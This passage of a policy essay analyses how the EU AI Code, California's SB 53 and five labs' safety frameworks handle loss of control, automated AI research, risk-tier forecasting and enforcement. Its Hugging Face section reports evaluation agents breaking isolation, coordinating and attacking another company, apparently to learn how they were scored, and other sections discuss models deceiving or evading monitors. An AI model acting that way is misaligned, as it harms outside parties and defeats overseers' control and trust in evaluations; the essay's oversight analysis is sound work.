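Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so "soon", a signatory must take steps to make or keep them acceptable before it proceeds. It must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Because the measure covers development, a signatory could have to interrupt a training run. No other measure in the Code comes closer to meeting the first section's test of consequence, and neither state law has an equivalent.

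The company judges what is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself. It has to justify those criteria and leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after testing, safeguards that a model might subvert, and errors in the assessment itself. The company might estimate those errors from how accurate similar assessments have been, so if it underestimated its last model, it should leave a larger margin for the next one. Two companies with the same test results could still reach opposite decisions while both following the Code.

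Each signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It must say why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. It must also describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company handing more of its research to AI would have to describe this, along with its plans for the next six months of development, "including through the use of other AI models". Companies generally have to update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

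A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. It has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards. Timeline estimates could easily count as commercially sensitive, since they would tell competitors when a company expects its next breakthrough. Compared with California's published but redacted frameworks, this makes it easier for a regulator to judge a plan but harder for outsiders to find out whether one exists.

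### Loss of control and automated research

The Code directly addresses the risks people associate with superintelligence. Appendix 1 defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes including deception, power-seeking, self-improvement, and models creating or improving other AI systems on their own. The definition does not require that anyone die or that the harm come from a single incident. Signatories must define tiers for this risk, so they must also forecast when their models will reach the next tier.

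The Code's appendix lists automated AI research as a capability that could be a source of risk, along with the ability to self-replicate or evade human oversight, but not as one of the four named risks. METR found that most companies' voluntary frameworks already treat it as a danger in its own right. Under the Code, a signatory could instead base its loss-of-control tiers on deception and give research ability little weight. The AI Office might object that these tiers were not "appropriate", but the text does not settle whether they would be.

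SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover a gradual loss of human influence, but the EU Code is more likely to. The Code's definition of loss of control fits this risk badly, because each model still obeys its user. But signatories must also consider risks to society as a whole, and the Code's examples include concentration of power, economic security and democratic processes. If a company concluded that its models were contributing to a handover of decisions that people could not later reverse, it would have to assess that risk and decide whether it was acceptable. However, it could use criteria other than tiers, and the duty to forecast applies only to risks with tiers, so the company might never forecast a date for this one.

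There may also be a gap for models that never leave the company. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer that keeps its best model in-house and uses it only to build a successor might argue that the Act doesn't apply to that model yet. The AI Office could answer that Article 55 covers risks from development, and that a signatory's framework has to take into account the models the signatory is developing and using. The Office would have the stronger case if the company meant to sell the model eventually. Either way, a Model Report is due only around the time of release, whereas California's confidential summaries of internal use are normally due every three months.

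### A developer at tier 2

Suppose the first section's hypothetical developer, which expects AI to run all its research by the end of 2028, signs the Code and writes its framework in January 2027. To measure loss of control, it uses the longest AI research project that a model can finish without help, counted in the time a skilled person would need. (A real scale would also test whether the model could deceive its monitors.)

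Tier 2 on this scale is a one-week project, and the company's best model has just reached it. Tier 3 is a 16-week project, which is four doublings away. If the length doubles every four months, the company will reach tier 3 in 16 months, in May 2028. A doubling time of three months would bring that forward to January 2028, and one of six months would delay it to January 2029. The company isn't sure which rate will hold, so it files this estimate:

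| Date | Probability of having a tier-3 model by then |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | 25% |
| May 2028 | 50% |
| January 2029 | 75% |

It explains how it chose the doubling times and notes that progress could speed up as models do more of the research. Under tier 3, it writes that an independently built monitor will check every change a model makes to its successor's training.

This appears to meet the forecasting duty. The company defines a measurable tier that its model has not reached, sets a safeguard for that tier, and gives a probability distribution with reasons. But the framework has no tier 4. It gives no definition, safeguards or date for the system that the company expects at the end of 2028, about seven months after its central estimate for tier 3, or for superintelligence, which would be still further above tier 3.

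The AI Office could object that a scale ending at tier 3 is not "appropriate" when the company expects to pass that tier so quickly. The Code says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose, so that it stays "future-proof". But Measure 4.1 calls for "at least one" unreached tier, and that wording supports a company that supplies only one.

Even for tier 3, the framework partly fails one of the five tests, because it has a forecast but no deadline. The monitor must exist "once" a model reaches tier 3, but the framework doesn't require work on it to start in 2027 or finish by a certain month. The company could file the same page every year and build nothing until the forecast came true. Measure 4.2 would then require it to hold the model back or make the risk acceptable some other way.

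### Do next-tier forecasts add up to a plan?

One can argue that such laws do make developers plan for superintelligence, one tier at a time. When a model reaches tier 3, the company has to define tier 4, describe the safeguards for it and estimate when a model will reach it, and so on up the scale. If the company refuses to move up a tier until doing so is safe, it never needs to describe the highest tier while still at the lowest. It will also know far more about tier 4 once it has a tier-3 model to study. Planning this way addresses Karnofsky's worry about rigid promises that rest on bad guesses. The estimates should improve too, since the AI Office can compare each forecast with what happened.

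The case against this is mostly about time. A company that first works out the safeguards for a tier when it reaches the tier below has only the gap between the two in which to build them. If T₃ and T₄ are the dates when it reaches tiers 3 and 4, and L₄ is the time it takes to build the tier-4 safeguards, then it will be ready only if

T₄ − T₃ ≥ L₄.

In the example, the gap is about seven months. The yearly assessment under Measure 1.3 helps a little. An assessment in January 2028 would look ahead to January 2029, so it should include the system expected at the end of 2028, which gives the company almost a year's notice. But if the tier-4 safeguards take 18 months to build and test, work has to start by the end of June 2027, when the company is still at tier 2 and the Code has not yet required it to consider tier 4. If the company starts in January 2028 instead, it will finish in July 2029,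 about six months late.

Recursive self-improvement would make this worse by shortening the time between tiers, while the safeguards for each new tier might well take longer to build. Karnofsky says Anthropic has already run into this problem with its level 4 safeguards.

Measure 4.2 tells the company to wait out those six months, but the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. It makes that decision when it has the most to lose by waiting, possibly with a competitor close behind. A defender of the Code would say that it doesn't need to schedule the work, because a company that starts late will be delayed. That would be convincing if somebody else made the decision. The Commission can step in, but its clearest powers are over models on the market, and this one may still be in the laboratory.

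Some choices also have consequences several tiers later. A company at tier 2 might adopt a training method that makes its models more capable but their written reasoning harder for people to follow. This may be harmless at first, because staff can check the work in other ways. By tier 4, reading the model's reasoning might be the only check that works, and the company may have built everything on the new method. The Code suggests that signatories tell the AI Office when a model's reasoning becomes less legible, which would at least alert officials. But a series of steps that each look acceptable can still lead to a model the company can't make safe.

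Next-tier forecasts therefore work as a plan only if the time between tiers is longer than the time companies need to prepare for them. That may be true for some risks, such as help with biological weapons, where companies can reuse many filters and access controls from one model to the next. It is least likely to be true for a company trying to automate its own research. In that case, the AI Office would learn from the company's forecast that it expected to reach the next tier soon, but the Code wouldn't require the company to start preparing for the tier after that.

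### Who reads the forecasts?

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter doubted that the AI Office could make full use of what it received. In a statement issued when the Commission published the Code in July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute prints above the chapter's text, they praised the Office's staff but said that urgent deadlines took up the staff's time. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI.

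The chairs also asked for a regular process for updating the chapter, such as every two years, with emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix to the safety section with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. The chapter's final version has four appendices on other subjects, so the recommendations now appear only in the chairs' statement.

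The chairs got part of what they wanted on updates. The Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which puts the first review no later than the summer of 2027, and may propose a streamlined process. But it will invite signatories to sign any new text. This would make it hard for an emergency update to take effect immediately, because a company could keep to the old version or leave.

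The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit may also have to watch more companies than the chairs intended. They drafted the chapter for 5 to 15 providers and warned that the rules might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changed the computing threshold or its priorities.

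In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and that the Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also requested. That account of the Office's preparations does not mention a foresight unit. The panel and the adviser could do some of the foresight work, but the chairs had asked for a permanent team dedicated to it.

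The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, took up forecasting at its third meeting. Members considered how to estimate when models will reach higher risk tiers, and whether to combine the companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes the estimates as a proposal, although they have been in the Code since its publication. A combined forecast would let officials see whether several companies expect to reach dangerous capabilities in the same year. But each company defines its own tiers, and one company's tier 3 may be equivalent to another's tier 2, so the companies will need to agree on what they are forecasting before the AI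 Office can combine their estimates.

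## What have developers published, and has anyone enforced it?

The timeline estimates that companies write under the EU Code do not appear to be public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the best place to look for one, since it is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer document OpenAI must give the AI Office. It has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but no date or probability for reaching any of them. OpenAI may still have given the AI Office its estimates, because the Code lets a company leave commercially sensitive material out of the summary. Outsiders have only remarks like Karnofsky's about how soon Anthropic's leadership thought its models might cross the relevant thresholds.

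### What the frameworks cover

Four other developers have published frameworks that can be compared with OpenAI's. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) both reached their current versions in April 2026. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February. xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI (2026) replaced it on 30 June. The table uses the December text, which was in force for the law's first six months.

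| Developer | Most advanced system described | Automated AI research | Dates | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI that beats top experts at most complex projects and can evade monitoring | Self-improvement is a listed cause of loss of control, but has no tier of its own | Yearly review only | No deployment until the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic (version 3.0) | AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Part of that threshold | A roadmap of safety goals | A pause only in some circumstances, depending partly on competitors |
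| Google DeepMind | AI that can do the work of any Google team improving AI | Two levels, for acceleration and full automation | Yearly review only | No release or high-risk internal use, but development can continue |
| Meta | AI that does a senior research engineer's work or evades its monitors | Tests for both research ability and faster AI progress | Yearly review that looks 12 months ahead | Development continues only if the risk is acceptable |
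| xAI (December 2025) | No tier for later systems | xAI may publish how much of its code AI writes | None; xAI may survey staff for forecasts | xAI may shut a system down temporarily |

OpenAI's top tier for loss of control describes a model close to superintelligence. A tier-3 model is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control. The framework therefore passes the first section's test of reach, but it fails the test of measures because OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations without matching any of them to a tier. The company relies partly on classifiers, automated detection and human review after launch to find out whether a model needs more safeguards. A tier-3 model, as OpenAI defines it, might evade this kind of monitoring. The company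 also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, so the definition may change before any model meets it.

Google DeepMind deals most directly with automated AI research. A model reaches its acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up well beyond historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company warns that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach much more powerful capabilities, which could be catastrophic without an effective defence.

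The acceleration level gives poor warning, because a model reaches it only after speeding up research. Google DeepMind partly solves this by setting alert thresholds slightly below each level, which prompt it to draw up a response plan. But these thresholds are meant to catch a model that might reach the level before the next round of testing, and safeguards can take much longer to build than the time between rounds. In the previous section's example, safeguards took 18 months, so an alert a few months ahead would have come too late.

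Google DeepMind also puts off choosing many of its safeguards. It writes that it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the level in question. This is much the same as Karnofsky's defence, and nearly the opposite of planning as the first section described it. The company does recommend one measure in advance for the automation level, which is level 4 of a security scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level 4 includes isolated model weights and better-protected data centres. But Google DeepMind insists that the whole field must adopt this, and it allows itself to accept less if its security matches what others apply to similar models, so it could decide not to reach level 4 if no competitor did.

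Meta's framework opens with the aim of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone". None of its thresholds describes such a system, but they cover part of the route to one. Meta's catastrophic outcomes include AI development speeding up until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta first tests whether a model can reliably finish software tasks that take a professional at least two hours. If it can, Meta tests it on research tasks typical of a senior engineer improving AI at the company. Meta also looks for faster progress across the field, and would take it as a sign of this if models kept mastering new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release. This sign, like Google DeepMind's acceleration level, appears only once the acceleration is under way.

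Meta plans to develop safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) before its models show the capabilities in its harder tests, but it gives no deadline and does not say what those safety cases would have to prove. Meta has also considered the gradual loss of human influence, which SB 53 almost certainly leaves out. Meta describes people handing oversight to AI and losing the skills to supervise it, until they can no longer intervene when a system goes wrong. However, Meta treats this as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it, and its criteria for a catastrophic outcome exclude harms that unfold gradually and can still be remedied.

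The frameworks differ most in what happens when safeguards are late. Meta's 2025 framework prescribed "Stop" for a model at the critical threshold. The April 2026 version changed this to "Develop with Mitigations", which lets Meta continue if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Read literally, the new rule still forbids unsafe development, so the change may matter less than the labels suggest. But the framework now starts from conditions for continuing rather than from a halt, and Meta's own executives decide whether a model meets those conditions. In December 2025, before Meta and Anthropic made their changes, METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development.

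OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. Google DeepMind applies a similar rule to releases and to high-risk internal use, which includes automating AI research. The rule on internal use may be the most useful commitment in any of the five documents, because the company could not use a model this way until it judged the safeguards adequate. But the rule does not require those safeguards for further development, so the model could become more capable while the company worked on them.

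xAI committed itself to least. In its December text it called the escape of a superintelligent system "speculation" and wrote that exact scenarios for loss of control are hard to specify. Even if letting a system run would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, xAI wrote only that it "may" shut the system down.

None of the five passes the test of outside judgement. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a deployment. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, shows material changes in its framework to a board committee, and "may" ask outside experts for their views. Google DeepMind refers decisions to "the appropriate governance function", and its short, one-paragraph governance section names no officer or committee. The essay *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but calls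 that section thin and criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement.

### Legal documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document for legal compliance and a separate, more ambitious voluntary one. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and incident response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as a voluntary policy.

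OpenAI (2026) made the same division when it announced its legal framework on 28 May. It called its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach and said the policy goes beyond current legal requirements. It said the legal framework is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of the frontier AI laws.

The two documents differ most on automated research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a critical threshold for self-improvement. A model would cross it by fully automating AI research, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. The legal document has no threshold for the speed of AI progress and no promise to halt development at a named capability.

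Companies can have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI points out that its voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes and does not depend on their computing thresholds. A company may also want to try a practice before making it a legal duty.

But the split affects what the state can enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework. If that framework is the legal document, the developer is probably not required to keep a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The Attorney General could argue otherwise, since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The ban on misleading statements would also apply to a voluntary policy, but it would only prohibit a company from misrepresenting what it was doing, not from openly dropping a promise.

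### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready, replacing it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

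So the commitment that came closest to meeting the test of consequence now depends on how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is. Anthropic would be most likely to pause when far ahead and least likely when a rival was close behind, which is when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer achieves little if less careful ones carry on. That is a serious argument, but it leaves the company with no fixed response to being unprepared in a close race.

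SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from changing the pledge. Developers must justify material changes to the safety framework the law requires, but the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so this duty probably did not apply. If it had, Anthropic would have needed only to explain the change, which it did at length anyway.

Version 3.0 replaces the old structure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work, such as research into much stronger security and into automated attacks on its own models to find weaknesses. Anthropic treats these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and will grade its own progress against them. In the Risk Reports, it assesses how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work, with outside review in some circumstances. The new policy also separates what Anthropic intends to do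 alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's position on security is similar, and at both companies some of the strongest protections depend on what competitors do.

In one way, the roadmap is closer to a plan than the policy it replaced, because it lists work for staff to do now. The old policy had a trigger and, by Karnofsky's account, only abstract goals for the safeguards tied to it. A roadmap goal with a deadline would also meet the test of date. But if Anthropic misses the goal, it gives itself a poor grade and can still train the next model. Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report, but Anthropic still decides whether to train or release a model.

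Karnofsky would reply that a goal people are working towards does more good than a pledge nobody could keep without stopping the company. He may be right about the effect on staff, but outsiders can't easily check whether the work is on course to be finished before the system that needs it unless Anthropic also publishes when it expects that system. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits, but also recommends that the company reverse parts of version 3.0.

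### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect gaps shared by all twelve.

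A checklist shows why a company lost marks, but it measures only what the company writes. A developer could score well by publishing a thorough document and ignoring it, and would score badly if its good practices were unpublished. The percentage of criteria met also doesn't measure how safe a developer is, because one missing safeguard could matter more than the other 64 criteria together.

xAI's December framework shows how a company might satisfy a criterion without achieving much. It contained two numerical limits for deployment, and numbers are something assessors rightly ask for. Under one of them, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Under the other, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it otherwise states when someone puts it under pressure. A model that lied in 49%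 of cases would have passed. Meta also gives figures for MASK, requiring a score of at least 40% once a model has reached certain capabilities, and describes them as illustrative and subject to revision.

The checklist results are also out of date for the five companies discussed here, which have all replaced their frameworks or issued new ones since December 2025. Some changes should raise a company's score, such as Meta's new section on loss of control, and others should lower it, such as Meta's move away from "Stop".

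The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index relies on the judgement of seven expert reviewers, who gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety. The institute found that all five developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these "have weak teeth". It said some lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. The five texts support these criticisms unevenly, since Meta names its decision-makers and Google DeepMind does not.

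Reviewers can notice when a number is too weak to matter, which a checklist may miss, but their grades are harder to reproduce. Another seven experts might have given a C or an F. The existential safety grade also covers more than whether a company has a plan. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days after OpenAI announced its legal framework and almost four weeks before xAI's new one took effect.

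Every company scored low in both assessments. This agreement carries some weight because the assessments use very different methods, but they aren't independent. Both rely mainly on the same public documents and on assessors who think companies should manage risk more formally. Someone who shares Karnofsky's doubts about rigid commitments might dispute some of the criteria, but it would be harder to dispute that none of the five frameworks in the table gives a date by which the safeguards for its most advanced system must be ready.

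### Has anyone enforced the laws?

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI therefore needed safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and had released it without them. OpenAI denied any breach. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

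SB 53 turned a disagreement over a voluntary policy into a possible violation of state law, and the Midas Project could make its case by comparing two public documents. But the duty is weak in one respect, because a court would have had to interpret a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. In May OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. A similar complaint about a later model would have to be based on that document, which doesn't tie any particular safeguard to a high cyber rating.

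As of early October 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have brought a public case against any developer under SB 53. That is weak evidence that developers have complied, because prosecutors often investigate in private and the law has been in force for only nine months. Only the Attorney General can sue under the act, so a watchdog cannot test its reading of the law in court if the Attorney General does not act on its complaint.

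In Europe, enforcement so far consists mainly of requests for information that the Commission made in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine providers. This fits the AI Office's preference for discussion before formal measures. The requests could still affect companies' planning, because officials can ask how a company arrived at a forecast or what it has done to prepare. But the Commission might not publish the answers, and no fine under these rules appears to be public.

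### Was the Hugging Face breach a reportable incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which also investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were meant to be isolated from one another.

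California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. On the public facts, the breach does not fit three of them, and it is debatable whether it fits the fourth.

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No death or injury reported |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | An AI-run cyberattack is a listed kind of event, but no reported harm comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
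| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, and so demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

It is debatable whether the agents' conduct met the act's deception requirement. They got around a control by coordinating when they should have been isolated. But the act requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and an agent can break a rule without deceiving anyone. METR thought the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. If the agents wanted to fool the scorer, they were arguably trying to deceive OpenAI about their abilities, but that differs from deceiving it to escape its controls.

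OpenAI might also point out that the agents were in an evaluation. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because the exercise tested hacking ability and, as far as is publicly known, was not designed to make agents deceive their developer. On catastrophic risk, the attack by hundreds of agents on a real company is strong evidence that models could run a damaging cyberattack without meaningful oversight. OpenAI could reply that a containment failure in one evaluation is weak evidence of how its models behave in normal use.

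If the breach did count, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or until 4 August counting from 20 July. The public cannot find out whether it did, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law. From January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised annual summary, which may show that a developer reported something of this kind. OpenAI makes the first judgement about whether an event is reportable. It says its staff investigate an incident and then check it against the legal criteria. A regulator would need to know the facts to disagree. Much of the information about this incident became public because the agents attacked another company, which disclosed it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the state might have learned of the incident only from a confidential summary of risks from internal use.

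The Attorney General may have a better argument under developers' duty to follow their own frameworks. One security measure in OpenAI's framework is that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a closed environment with limited access to outside networks. About six weeks after OpenAI announced this framework, its agents were inside another company's systems. The state could ask whether OpenAI had applied the measure to that evaluation.

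OpenAI could argue that the words "by default" allow exceptions, that the framework covers internal models only "in some cases", and that a safeguard that fails is different from one that was never put in place. Some of these arguments might succeed. But the Attorney General could at least investigate without having to prove deception or wait for someone to be hurt, because OpenAI had written down a specific measure. There would be much less to investigate if it had promised only "appropriate" security.

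## Can a duty to publish make a company plan?

Specific promises like OpenAI's give regulators something to enforce, but a company's lawyers may respond by promising less in the next version. Whether a duty to publish leads companies to plan depends largely on which effect is stronger. The AI laws are too new to settle this, but for decades governments have required factories, food companies and banks to write plans.

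### How publishing could lead to planning

Suppose a law made the first section's hypothetical developer write about its 2028 system, the one it expects to run all its research. The employee assigned to write this would have to ask colleagues who will monitor the system and when the monitor will be ready. If nobody knows, the company would at least learn that it has no answer. But the law needs a heading that requires this information, and none of California's ten does. The employee must also be able to recognise a bad answer. Companies have built filters against biological misuse before, so a missing one is easy to spot. With superintelligence, the employee could fill in every heading and still miss whatever turns out to matter.

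Once a company has published a promise, its staff can use it in arguments. A researcher who wants to delay a training run has a much stronger case if the framework says "If the monitor fails its trials, we do not start", especially if breaking that promise is illegal. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's framework with this kind of pressure on the company's safeguards against misuse. For a system that doesn't exist yet, the promise has to depend on something staff can see beforehand, such as a failed trial, because a promise to stop "if the risk is too high" doesn't help them much when the chief executive thinks it isn't.

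Outsiders can also compare companies. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel describe how stakeholders use mandatory disclosures to press firms to change. This works best when every firm reports in the same unit. American manufacturers report their toxic releases in pounds, so a local newspaper can rank the plants in its area. AI developers each define their own risk tiers, and there is no common unit for a risk that has never materialised. A company might also feel less pressure to plan if its competitors' frameworks show that they are equally unprepared.

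Publication also exposes a company to punishment for false statements, but only those that some fact could prove false. "Our monitor passed its trials in June" is either true or false today. "We believe our approach will keep a superintelligent system under control" is very hard to disprove before such a system exists, unless the state can show that the company didn't believe it. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer that the company state beliefs and aims rather than facts when it writes about later systems.

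Finally, a company that has to explain every material change may keep a safeguard it would otherwise have dropped quietly. This works only if readers can tell a good reason from an excuse. If a chemical company removed a safety valve, critics could point to accidents that such valves had prevented elsewhere. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, critics could not point to any disaster the pledge had prevented, so they could only answer the company's arguments with their own.

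All of these effects are plausible for models that companies already have, but they could extend to later systems only if someone first makes companies write about those systems in terms outsiders can check.

### Why a company might promise less

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework but probably not for writing a weak one, so each specific promise adds a little legal risk and a vague one adds almost none. For example, a company that promises to finish a monitor by June 2028 can break the law by finishing it in August, but it would be very hard to prove a violation if the framework said only that the company "works to develop appropriate oversight."

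The fines are small for a leading developer. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). At $20 billion a year, the company takes in about $38,000 a minute ($20 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes).

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
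| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $20 billion = $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's limit of $1 million per violation. The gap widens as revenue grows. At $60 billion, the EU could fine the company $1.8 billion, while California's limit would stay the same. California's Attorney General could allege several violations at once, but would need 600 to match even the $600 million fine.

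These maximums matter most when a promise becomes expensive to keep. Suppose a company has promised to pause if its monitor isn't ready, and pausing would cost it $300 million in lost business. One California violation would cost it at most $1 million, so the fine alone wouldn't make pausing worthwhile. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the lost business only if the company put its chance of receiving that fine above 50% ($300 million ÷ $600 million). That is a high chance to expect, because breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine.

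If a $1 million penalty is too small to make a developer keep its promises, it is also too small to discourage the developer from making them. The pressure to write vaguely probably comes more from the other consequences of a lawsuit. A state investigation could reveal internal emails, and a ruling that the company broke a safety law would worry its customers and investors. The company can easily reduce that risk by changing a few words in its framework.

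Other pressures push companies to say more. New York will require companies to describe their practices "in detail", the EU Code calls for a state-of-the-art framework, and a company may want to impress the researchers it hopes to hire. OpenAI's legal framework does promise less than its voluntary policy, as the theory predicts, but the company has ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. Checking whether the legal frameworks get vaguer with each yearly revision would be a better test, but most have not yet had their first.

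### Making companies plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain how governments can regulate planning directly. They divide a company's work into planning, acting and output. A regulator can control how a factory acts by telling it which filter to fit, or control its output by limiting what leaves the chimney. Management-based regulation controls planning by requiring the factory to study its own hazards, choose measures against them and check that those measures work.

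Rules dating from 1996 require American meat and poultry plants to write their own safety plans. A plant maps each stage of production and finds the points where it can control contamination. It sets a limit for each point, such as a temperature, and writes down what staff will do if the limit isn't met. The government doesn't choose the limits, but its inspectors can see the plan and the records.

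Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits problems where officials can't easily measure the harm and where companies differ too much, or change too fast, for a single technical rule. The few frontier developers work in similar ways, but their methods change quickly. Officials also can't measure how close a company has come to a disaster that has never happened. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends the approach for AI in general, arguing that fixed guardrails are unrealistic.

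Disclosure alone is a weaker tool. Coglianese and Lazer count it as an elementary form of management-based regulation when it is meant to change how managers behave, because planning starts with collecting information. SB 53 requires more than disclosure for current models, but for later ones it mostly holds developers to whatever they choose to write.

Coglianese and Lazer's model helps explain why that combination is a problem. A company will plan voluntarily if it expects to gain more from carrying out the plan than it spends on planning. Once it has a plan, it will carry it out if doing so is still profitable. The government's task depends on which of these conditions holds.

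| Does planning look worthwhile to the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness to see how the company planned |
| No | No | Both |

They warn against enforcing only the carrying out of plans that companies make voluntarily. In their example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it on average. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal something good for the public that the government would force the company to do at a cost of $2 million. The average becomes

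10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million = −$100,000,

and the company is better off not planning at all. If it does plan, it has a reason to hide what it finds.

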